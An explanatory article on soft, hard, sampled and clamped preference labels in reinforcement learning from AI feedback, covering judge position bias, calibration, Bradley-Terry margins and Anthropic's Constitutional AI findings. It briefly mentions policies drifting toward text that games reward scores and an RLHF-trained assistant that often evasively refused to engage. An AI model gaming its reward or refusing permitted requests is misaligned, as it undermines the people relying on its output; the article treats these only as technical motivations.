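# Soft and hard preference labels from AI feedback models

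## How does an AI model's judgement become a training label?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model by using another language model to compare pairs of responses. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, paid workers read two responses and mark the better one, and the training data usually records only their choice, A or B. A language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, so its judgement can be recorded either as a choice (A), called a hard label, or as a probability (62 percent for A), called a soft label.

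The choice between soft and hard labels matters because the label is the only information from the comparison that reaches the later stages of training. In 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried both kinds and reported much better results with soft labels, at least when the labeling model did not reason in writing first.

### From a prompt to a policy

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to make Anthropic's assistant harmless without human judgements of harm. They used prompts meant to provoke bad answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model had generated another 140,335. The assistant produced two responses to a prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, then received the conversation, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing between them, picked at random from a list of 16.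 One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's input ended with "The answer is:", so that a letter was the natural continuation.

The feedback model's answer became a preference label. Bai and colleagues made 182,831 of these labels, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both. A reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model) is a language model that outputs a numerical score for any response to any prompt. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant (now called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

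Google researchers followed the same chain for summaries and for dialogue. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, whose policies did about as well as policies from human feedback, or better, write the goal of the last stage as

(1 − β) × reward − β × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β (0.05 in their runs) sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because a policy can otherwise drift into odd text that happens to earn high scores. For the question of labels the formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. The reward enters the sum as a number and competes with the penalty, so it matters how far apart the reward model places two responses, and not only which one it places higher.

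### Reading a probability off the model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and software usually reports these as logarithms. Suppose that after "The answer is:" the log-probability of "A" is −0.9 and that of "B" is −1.6. Exponentiating gives 0.407 and 0.202. These do not add up to 1, because the model also gave some probability to other tokens, so the next step is to normalise over the two answers:

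0.407 / (0.407 + 0.202) = 0.668.

Bai and colleagues used normalised probabilities, such as the probability for response A, as their training targets. Lee and colleagues did the same with the tokens "1" and "2".

Normalising hides the total probability of the two answers. Log-probabilities of −5.9 and −6.6 also give 0.668, even though more than 99 percent of the probability then lies on tokens that are not answers. This problem occurs in practice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, gave five small open models pairs of responses and told them to answer in exactly one character. On a benchmark of technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have opened with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, in at least one of the two possible orders. When the researchers compared the answer tokens' probabilities on those pairs anyway, the winner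 changed with the order of presentation 90 percent of the time. In 827 of the 829 cases where it changed, the winner was whichever response came first. How often a model opens without a verdict depends heavily on the set-up. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, always opened with a verdict on a benchmark of shorter tasks. Ending the prompt with "The answer is:" probably helps too, though Villuri and colleagues did not test this.

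Even a model that begins its answer with a verdict may favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. The same position won both times on 18 percent of pairs for the large model, 21 percent for the small one and 56 percent for the extra-small one. In these cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first response, and the two smaller models the second. Position bias also varies among newer models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on the same set of summaries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position effect, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position.

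Lee and colleagues' remedy is to keep both readings and average them. In the reversed prompt the response that used to be A stands in the second place, so its probability is now that of the token "B". Say it comes to 0.58. The average is

(0.668 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.624,

and this is the feedback model's probability for response A. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use the same recipe with current open models. It offers some protection against forced readings as well, since a reading that sticks to the first place in both orders averages out near 0.5. (That is an inference: Villuri and colleagues counted changed verdicts and did not average probabilities.)

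Averaging can hide a real preference when the order bias is strong. If response A gets 0.99 in one order and 0.10 in the other, the average is 0.545, almost a tie. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates a separate order effect for each judge and removes it before computing the preference. For a single pair, that idea amounts to averaging the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than the probabilities, which gives 0.77. In the milder worked example, the two methods agree to within 0.001. In the extreme case, 0.77 is the better estimate if position adds a constant shift to a real preference, but 0.545 is closer to the truth if a preference that reverses with the order was weak to begin with, as Badshah and colleagues assume when they treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

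### Four labels from one number

The 0.624 can be turned into a training label in four common ways. A soft label is the probability itself. A thresholded label gives 1 to whichever response is above 0.5. A sampled label is the result of a coin toss weighted by the probability. A clamped label is the probability kept within fixed limits, here 0.4 and 0.6.

| Probability for A | Soft | Thresholded | Sampled | Clamped |
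|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 in 52% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.624 | 0.624 | 1 | 1 in 62.4% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 in 99% of draws, otherwise 0 | 0.6 |

The soft label keeps both the direction and the strength of the model's preference, along with any error in the strength. Thresholding discards the strength, so a near coin flip at 0.52 and a near certainty at 0.99 become the same hard label.

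A single sampled label doesn't record how strong the preference was, and in the worked example it points to the less favoured response 37.6 percent of the time. Over many similar pairs, however, the share of 1s approaches 0.624, so the dataset as a whole keeps the information about strength, but with added noise. Clamping preserves the direction of the preference and any differences in strength between 0.4 and 0.6. It moves probabilities outside that range to the nearest limit, so no label is ever confident. Bai and colleagues chose these limits for feedback models that reason in writing before they answer, whose probabilities were otherwise close to 0 or 1.

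### When the interface returns only text

All of this requires access to the token probabilities, which anyone running an open model has. Commercial services vary. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) obtained probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, while Villuri and colleagues used only open models, saying that frontier services do not expose token probabilities. Many judging prompts do not ask for probabilities anyway. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, reprints a well-known prompt that asks for an explanation and then a final "A", "B" or, for a tie, "C".

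A text-only service returns a hard label, and the type of hard label depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0, which Lambert describes as a common choice for judges, the model always writes its most likely token, so the label is thresholded. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so the label is sampled. Repeating the question at temperature 1 and counting the answers therefore estimates the soft label, but this takes many repetitions. A hundred repetitions of the worked example would estimate its soft label, 0.624, with a standard error of about 0.05.

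Some ways of producing a soft label need less computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking the judge to compare the two responses in both orders, keeping the verdict if it stays the same and recording a tie if it changes. This gives a crude soft label of 0, 0.5 or 1. Another method is to ask the judge for a numerical probability. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), the judge instead scores each response, and a logistic curve fitted to human choices converts the difference in scores into a probability. However, in 11.6 percent of that paper's decisive comparisons, the judge chose the response it had scored lower.

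Keeping only the judge's text verdict usually makes its judgements less accurate, even before any training begins. Wang and colleagues compared the judge's single most likely answer with a probability-weighted average of all possible answers. The average agreed with the reference preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judge chose between two responses without written reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark only from 89.7 to 90.5 percent, but raised that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 58.9 to 68.6 percent. This is partly because two text verdicts that disagree when the order of the responses is swapped cancel into a tie, while two probabilities almost always still favour one response when combined.

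### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model gives each response a score, while a label concerns a pair. The link between them is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. As Lambert presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and item i beats item j with probability

strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

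P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin, which is one response's score minus the other's. A margin of 0 gives 50 percent, a margin of 0.51 gives the 62.4 percent in the worked example, and a margin of 4.6 gives 99 percent. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction because the margins stay the same. Normalising over two answer tokens is the same operation, since the difference between −0.9 and −1.6 is 0.7, and the logistic function of 0.7 is 0.668.

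Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. With q for the label and P for the reward model's predicted probability that A wins, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

−[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)].

For a hard label of 1, the second term is zero, leaving −log P, the standard loss in RLHF. Lee and colleagues kept both terms and trained on soft labels such as 0.6 and 0.4. The same formula works for both kinds of label. Lambert reports that even when human annotators give graded ratings, the most common practice is to reduce them to a chosen and a rejected response.

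### Calibration and how to measure it

A soft label of 0.624 is more useful than a hard one only if the number reflects how likely the verdict is to be right. The usual test is calibration. A feedback model is calibrated if about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. A verdict normally counts as right if it matches a human choice or a known correct answer.

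The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group verdicts into bins by stated probability and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of verdicts that are correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. For example, 100 verdicts might fall into two bins. The first has 60 verdicts with an average stated probability of 0.6, and 33 of them (55 percent) are correct, so the gap is 0.05. The second has 40 verdicts with an average of 0.9, and 28 of them (70 percent) are correct, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

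Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the verdicts are binned, and papers do this differently. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses ten bins with equal numbers of verdicts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) sorts 490 pairs into five bins of equal width and averages the gaps between predicted and actual win rates without weighting them by bin size, so its summary figures are informative but are not ECE in the usual sense. The average gap was 0.27 for probabilities taken from answer tokens and 0.12 for probabilities the model wrote out as numbers. In the top bin, the token probabilities for response A averaged 0.98, but A won 61 percent of the time.

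Confidence scores can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, so a low ECE alone doesn't settle the matter in favour of written-out numbers. A model that is right three times out of four and always states 0.75 has an ECE of exactly 0. Badshah and colleagues found something similar when they tested Llama-3.1-70B on human votes from the Chatbot Arena website. The model's written confidence had a lower ECE than its averaged token probabilities (0.073 against 0.112), but it separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

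The Brier score catches such cases. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and it needs no bins. Three verdicts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, of which the middle one is wrong, give (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.27. Stating 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so the one confident mistake outweighs the gains from the two correct verdicts. The score also rewards honesty because, as Wang and colleagues explain, its expected value is lowest, and so best, when the stated probability equals the true one. If response A really would win 62.4 percent of the time, a label of 0.624 has an expected score of 0.235, and a label of 1 has 0.376.

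*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports both the Brier score and the log loss. The log loss has the same property and the same formula as the cross-entropy above, except that the actual outcome replaces the label. It is infinite when something happens that was given a probability of 0, so the paper first clips all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

These measures can quantify what a hard verdict discards. Badshah and colleagues ran four open models on three benchmarks, showing them each pair of responses in both orders. They derived a confidence from each pair of readings, either by averaging the probabilities or by counting whether the two discrete choices agreed. Both methods gave the same final verdicts, and so the same accuracies, but averaging gave a lower ECE in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The gap was sometimes wide (0.104 against 0.152 for the 7-billion-parameter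 Qwen2.5 model on RewardBench) and sometimes trivial (0.169 against 0.177 for the 14-billion-parameter version on Chatbot Arena).

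## What does a reward model learn from a probability that it cannot learn from a bare choice?

Under the cross-entropy loss, a soft label gives the reward model a target for the distance between two scores, while a hard label only indicates which score should be higher. With hard labels, the distance depends on other things, such as how long training lasts and how often similar pairs carry opposite labels.

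### The margin that minimises the loss

Write d for the margin and σ(d) for its logistic function, the predicted probability that A wins. For a label q, the loss is then

L(d) = −[q ln σ(d) + (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))].

Training moves the margin down the slope of this loss. The derivative of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of ln(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d), so the slope (the gradient) is

−q(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − q)σ(d) = σ(d) − q.

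This is the predicted probability minus the label. If the label is 0.6 and the reward model predicts 0.5, the slope is −0.1 and training raises the margin. If the reward model predicts 0.9, the slope is +0.3 and training lowers it. The loss is lowest where the prediction equals the label, which happens at

d = ln(q / (1 − q)).

A label of 0.6 has a target margin of 0.405, and a label of 0.9 has a target margin of 2.197. Thresholding turns both labels into 1, so they no longer distinguish the weak preference from the strong one. The slope of the loss becomes σ(d) − 1 for both pairs. It is −0.5 at a margin of 0, −0.1 at 2.197 and −0.01 at 4.6, and it stays negative at every finite margin. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin is optimal.

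*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same loss as the KL divergence between the label's probabilities and the reward model's, plus the label's entropy, which training cannot change. That entropy is the lowest loss any reward model can reach on the pair. It is 0.673 for a label of 0.6 and 0 for a hard label, so a higher training loss on soft labels does not show that the reward model is worse.

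A real reward model cannot set each margin separately, because all its scores come from the same parameters. But the margins can still grow without limit if the model orders every training pair correctly. Doubling all the scores then doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair, however large the margins already are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a similar scaling argument to prove that minimising a logistic loss drives the margins to infinity on a finite dataset that a model can order perfectly. The simplest case is a reward model in which only the last, linear layer is trained. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that fitting such a model is ordinary logistic regression, which statisticians have long known to have this problem.

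*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts the logistic loss with the hinge loss, which falls to zero once the margin passes a chosen size. Both losses produce a similar boundary between winning and losing responses, but only the logistic loss keeps increasing the size of the predictions.

### A thousand similar pairs

Sampled and thresholded labels are both hard and may be identical on any single pair, but they differ greatly over a whole dataset. Suppose that 1,000 pairs are so alike that the reward model gives them all the same margin, and that the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.55 in every pair.

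With soft labels, the best margin is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Sampling gives roughly 550 labels of 1 and 450 labels of 0. The total slope is then 1000σ(d) − 550, which is zero at the same margin. The number of 1s varies from one dataset to the next with a standard deviation of about 16, so the fitted margin will usually fall between 0.08 and 0.33. This noise comes from sampling, which gives each label a variance of q(1 − q), here 0.2475.

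Thresholding gives 1,000 labels of 1. The reward model receives the same data as if the feedback model had been 99 percent sure each time, and the margin grows as long as training continues. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would all have the same label.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this result in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over random labels equals the loss at the average label. Any labelling scheme whose labels average to the true preference therefore has the same expected loss, whether annotators can choose from two values, three or five. They call this condition "wisdom of the crowd". Sampled labels satisfy it if the feedback model's probabilities are right. Thresholded labels generally violate it, and in the example they average 1 instead of 0.55.

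Sampled hard labels and soft labels give the same expected loss, but sampled labels can mislead when data are scarce. With ten similar pairs instead of 1,000, there is a 26 percent chance that most of the sampled labels favour B. With a single pair, no finite margin minimises the loss. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response should beat the third 73 percent of the time, so there is a 27 percent chance that the single comparison favours the third. If it does, the fitted reward model places the third response infinitely far above the first. A soft label of 0.73 on that comparison would have given the correct margin of 1.

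Liu and colleagues tested the difference on language models. They took a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, had a 27-billion-parameter reward model compute a probability for each pair, and trained two smaller reward models either on the probabilities or on 0s and 1s drawn from them. On RewardBench, a benchmark unlike the training data, the smaller models reached the following accuracies, averaged over five runs:

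| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels, from 0 to 1 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Sampled | 76.7% | 82.4% |

The gap of about five points between soft and sampled labels is well beyond the variation between runs, but it is less clear that the theory explains it. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee for new data from the same source. Yet on held-out pairs from the same source, soft labels barely helped (93.8 against 93.3 percent for Llama, 94.0 against 93.7 for Gemma). The gain appeared on different data, which the theorem doesn't cover. The large reward model also led the RewardBench rankings at the time, so its probabilities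 there were probably better than a typical feedback model's would be.

If sampled labels are worse only because they are noisy, drawing many of them should remove the disadvantage. An experiment outside reward modelling fits this prediction. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 language models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. One training method used the exact probability of every possible next token as its target, and the other used 32 complete answers per prompt, sampled from the distribution. Both methods improved the models about equally. In a follow-up on four models, with nearly equal numbers of training steps (2,016 and 1,988), the results were statistically indistinguishable.

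Soft targets appeared to need less training than sampled ones. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the divergence from the correct token probabilities, measured on types of distribution absent from training, fell from 3.27 to 0.31 after 189 steps with soft targets and after 1,988 steps with sampled ones. But Baldelli and colleagues never stopped the sampled run early, so it might have reached 0.31 sooner. The short soft run also produced less accurate numbers for new settings of familiar distributions, until longer training closed the gap. The experiment did not test thresholded targets, and its target distributions were known exactly, which is never true of a preference.

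### What an inflated margin does to the policy

Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy then has a known form, which Zhu and colleagues use in their analysis: it multiplies the starting probability of every response by e^(score / β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The rescaling cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's, which leaves

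new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(d / β).

If the margin d is at the optimum for a soft label q, e^d equals the label's odds, q / (1 − q), so the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β. The table gives the multiplier for three soft labels and for a margin of 5, which training on hard labels might produce before it ends.

| Margin | Source of the margin | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
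|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.201 | Soft label of 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.405 | Soft label of 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 2.197 | Soft label of 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 5 | Hard labels, training stopped at 5 | 148 | 22,026 | 5 × 10^21 |

Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model writes response B 20 times as often as response A. The feedback model gives A a 0.55 probability of being the better response. With the margin from this soft label, the best policy still writes B about 13 times as often as A, which seems sensible for such a weak preference. With a margin of 5, it writes A about 1,100 times as often as B, even though the feedback model was nearly indifferent between them.

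An infinite margin would outweigh a penalty of any finite strength. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, if the third response wrongly won the single comparison, the policy would end up writing only that response, even though its true reward is 0.

The argument needs two qualifications. A weak penalty produces extreme preferences even from accurate margins. The weights that Lee and colleagues gave the reward and the KL divergence amount to a β of about 0.053 here. At the optimum, a soft label of 0.55 would then multiply the odds by 45, and one of 0.6 by about 2,200. (Reinforcement learning normally stops well short of the optimum, so these figures are limits and not forecasts.)

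The other qualification is that inflating every margin by the same factor is harmless. If every margin is five times too large, making the penalty weight β five times larger gives exactly the same policy, and developers tune β anyway. But no setting of β can restore the relative sizes of the margins if thresholding removes them. After thresholding, the pair at 0.55 and the pair at 0.9 may have the same margin, and then any penalty weak enough to let the policy act on the strong preference will let it act just as strongly on the weak one.

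### How hard labels can still give graded scores

Hard labels do not send every margin to infinity, since most reward models learn from them and are still useful. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, the 27-billion-parameter reward model that supplied the soft labels had itself learned from the same public dataset, which records only the better response in each pair. Its margins, divided by an adjustable constant and passed through the logistic function, were still graded finely enough to be worth teaching to other models.

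Short training is part of the explanation. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, used to avoid overfitting, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work at OpenAI in which the reward model's loss on test data could rise after the first pass. Margins also grow much more slowly as they get larger. If each update moved a margin in proportion to the slope of the loss, going from 0 to 10 would take about 145 times as many updates as going from 0 to 5. Stopping early therefore leaves finite margins. Pairs whose order is easy to learn will tend to get larger margins, and ease of learning may be related to strength of preference, though they aren't the same.

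Disagreement among similar pairs affects the margin more directly. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the feedback model gave 0.55 every time, but a real one would give, say, 0.62 on one pair and 0.47 on another, for reasons too subtle for a small reward model to detect. Suppose the probabilities follow a bell curve around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 69 percent of them then lie above 0.5, so thresholding gives about 690 labels of 1 and 310 labels of 0. The best margin is then finite, but at about 0.8 it is four times the target of 0.20. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would be about 1.7. The soft labels average 0.55 in both cases, so their target margin stays at 0.20. Thresholded labels can thus yield graded scores, but the grades depend partly on how much the feedback model's probabilities vary from pair to pair.

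Limited capacity matters here because a reward model large enough to tell all 1,000 pairs apart could fit each label separately, and disagreement among the labels would no longer keep the margins small. By this reasoning, the choice between soft and hard labels should matter more with larger reward models and longer training. Lee and colleagues trained theirs for two to three passes through the data.

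Sampled labels contain plenty of disagreement by design. Liu and colleagues measured how well each trained reward model matched the large model's probabilities on held-out pairs, using the same cross-entropy loss. The Llama model's loss was practically the same after training on soft labels (0.571) as on sampled ones (0.574). On familiar data, then, a reward model can recover the strength of preferences from 0s and 1s alone, provided they occur at the right rates.

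A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to the runaway margins that the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which carry a label of 0.5. With no ties, the Gemma model put 93.6 percent of held-out pairs in the right order, yet its loss against the large model's probabilities was 6.48. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693. An average loss of 6.48 is possible only if the margins average at least 5.8 in size, which corresponds to a predicted probability above 99.6 percent. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose slightly, to 94.7 percent. The Llama model showed the same pattern more mildly, with its loss falling from 1.04 to 0.33.

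A reward model can rank responses well even when the differences between its scores are badly wrong, and accuracy alone won't reveal the error. Leaving out the ties probably also removed many close calls, and with them much of the disagreement that would otherwise have limited the score differences. But models trained only on ties learned no useful order, because giving every response the same score fits that data perfectly.

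### Errors of confidence

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability. If the estimate is poor, the reward model learns the error along with the preference.

The error can be large. In the top bin of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the average probability is 0.98 but the win rate is 61 percent. A label of 0.98 sets a target margin of 3.9, while a label of 0.61 would set a margin of 0.45. With β = 0.5, these margins multiply the policy's odds by about 2,400 and 2.4, respectively. A soft label this overconfident is hardly better than a hard one. Clamping it to 0.6 would lower the target margin to 0.405, close to the correct 0.45.

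Collecting more data doesn't correct such an error, because every new label repeats it. Sampling doesn't either, since 98 percent of the sampled labels would favour A. Thresholding keeps the exaggeration from reaching the reward model, because 0.61 and 0.98 both become 1, but it does so by discarding all information about the strength of the preference, including any that was accurate.

Soft labels reduce the effect of a feedback model's mistakes when it is unsure. If it gives 0.52 to a response that is actually worse, the slope of the loss at a margin of 0 is −0.02 for the soft label and −0.5 for the thresholded one, so the mistake initially has 1/25 of the effect on the reward model. Soft labels offer almost no protection when the feedback model is wrong at 0.98, so their overall benefit depends on how confident it tends to be when it is wrong.

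Liu and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Training on a model's probabilities removes the noise from drawing individual labels but adds any systematic error the model has. Their proof that this lowers variance relative to the original labels assumes that the labelling model's errors average out to zero over repeated training runs. They concede that such a model is usually biased towards the labels it was trained on. In the extreme case, it reproduces those labels exactly, so its soft labels are the same as the hard ones.

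### Distillation and label smoothing

Learning from another model's probabilities is older than RLAIF. In knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized in 2015, a student model learns from a teacher model's output probabilities instead of the original labels. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) gives the standard explanation of why this helps, which is that a soft label can record that an image of a handwritten 3 looks somewhat like an 8 as well as like other 3s. Students often do better with these labels even when teacher and student are the same size, as Zhu and colleagues note in their account of Hinton's work. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, with the feedback model as the teacher.

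The analogy is limited because a soft label for a pair of responses contains only one independent number, the strength of the preference. A soft label for a digit contains ten probabilities, so it can show which wrong answers are nearly right. If the preference strength is unreliable, the label for the pair provides no other useful information beyond the choice.

Label smoothing is a cruder way to soften labels that doesn't require probabilities from a teacher model. It replaces every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε, where ε is a small constant chosen by the developer. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) proves that, under a smoothed logistic loss on individual responses, the score of a preferred response settles at ln((1 − ε) / ε) instead of growing without limit. The same formula gives the target margin between two responses under a smoothed Bradley-Terry loss. With ε = 0.1, that target is 2.197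 for every pair, whether the feedback model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

Smoothing therefore stops the runaway without adding information about individual pairs, which helps to separate two benefits of soft labels. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) makes the same distinction, describing soft labels as both a source of supervision and a form of regularisation, meaning a restraint on overfitting. If soft labels beat thresholded ones in an experiment, the cause may be the information in the probabilities or merely the absence of 0s and 1s. Smoothed thresholded labels would be the natural control, because they also avoid 0s and 1s but lack that information. The experiments by Liu and colleagues did not include this control.

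## What did Anthropic find when it compared soft, hard and clamped labels?

Anthropic's comparison of label types also lacked that control. Bai and colleagues reported its results as impressions rather than scores in the Constitutional AI paper, which appeared on 15 December 2022.

### Two feedback models

The comparison covered only the feedback model's labels for harmlessness, which made up 57 percent of the reward model's training data. The rest were crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness, which were hard even though the crowdworkers had indicated how strongly they preferred a response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the earlier project that collected this kind of data, left out the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

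Both responses in each harmlessness comparison came from a model that was already fairly harmless. To make it, Anthropic had a helpful assistant answer provocative prompts, criticise its answers and rewrite them, and then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning later started from this same model. The first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, so many pairs probably contained two acceptable answers. A label of 1 would exaggerate the difference between two such answers, so a label near 0.5 is more accurate.

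Bai and colleagues got immediate verdicts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. For verdicts after written reasoning, they used an assistant that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful, because it usually wrote better reasoning. They rewrote the question as a conversation in which the assistant's reply began with "Let's think step-by-step", and they put hand-written examples before it. The reasoning in each example includes a sentence stating which response is best, such as "Therefore, option (B) is the best response." After such a sentence, the model is almost certain to give one particular letter, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

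On 438 pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked themselves, the larger models chose correctly more often when they reasoned first. Averaging the probabilities from five separate pieces of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. The problem with the labels made with reasoning was therefore their confidence rather than a drop in accuracy.

### Soft against hard, and two clamps

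For immediate verdicts, Bai and colleagues report that soft labels "led to much better results than hard labels". For verdicts after reasoning, a comparable soft label would have required sampling several pieces of reasoning per pair, so they clamped the labels instead. Clamping between 0.2 and 0.8 "slightly improved results", and clamping between 0.4 and 0.6 improved them further. The researchers used the narrower range for the paper's main results with written reasoning. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

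These findings appear in a list of strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to make the responses better and more diverse. Bai and colleagues give no score for soft labels against hard ones or for either clamp, and they don't say how many times they trained each version. The phrase "much better results" is also unclear, and could mean less harmful answers, a less hectoring tone or more variety.

Two other strategies in the same list address the same faults. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory answers, and three of the 16 principles contain such a warning, including one against responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also found that drawing on 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle for every label. Bai and colleagues do not say whether they compared the labels before or after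 making these changes. If they compared them before, soft labels may have corrected faults that better principles would have corrected anyway.

Bai and colleagues describe the hard labels only as 0s and 1s, so Anthropic could have produced them by either thresholding or sampling. Thresholding seems more likely because it is the simplest way to turn a probability into a 0 or a 1, but that is a guess. If Anthropic sampled the labels, they differed from soft ones only by noise, and the theory does less to explain a large difference in results. However, Liu and colleagues did find sampled labels clearly worse on unfamiliar data.

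The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile. Soft labels were "much better" than hard ones, but the wider clamp helped only slightly, even though the labels it softened, which came from written reasoning, were almost hard already. Hard labels may do less damage when the verdicts are more accurate, or these descriptions may be too imprecise to compare because they come from informal comparisons.

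The results also don't show which limits are best. The narrower of the two clamps did better, but Bai and colleagues don't mention a narrower range, such as 0.45 to 0.55. Narrowing the clamp must eventually make the results worse, because labels all set to exactly 0.5 would contain no information.

### What crowdworkers thought of the policies

The paper does contain measurements, but they compare finished policies. Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each offered a response at every step, and they chose the one they preferred. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of various models, and converted them into Elo scores. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of D points means a win rate of

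1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model in other units. A margin of 1 between two reward-model scores equals about 174 Elo points, and the target margin for a label of 0.6 equals about 70.

The policy from written reasoning and clamped labels seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the policy from immediate verdicts and soft labels. Both were significantly more harmless than the policies from human feedback. (The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two harmless answers. That counted against the policy that human feedback had trained to be both helpful and harmless, which often refused to engage, and it probably raised the harmlessness scores of the policy trained only to be helpful. It probably mattered little between the two policies from AI feedback, which were almost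 never evasive.)

The differences were slight, and only the graphs show their size. If the harmlessness choices were spread evenly across the snapshots, each snapshot took part in about 680 of them. With that many choices, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or 13 Elo points. A gap of 10 or 20 Elo points between two policies would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

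Even a precisely measured gap between the policies' scores would reveal little about the labels, because the feedback differed in whether the feedback model reasoned, which model it was, how the prompt was formatted and whether the labels were soft or clamped. If reasoning improved the policy and clamping harmed it, the two effects could have largely cancelled out, but the opposite combination would fit the scores equally well. Training a policy on verdicts the helpful assistant gave without reasoning first would have been one way to separate the effects. Bai and colleagues measured how accurately such assistants judge test questions, but they report no policy trained this way.

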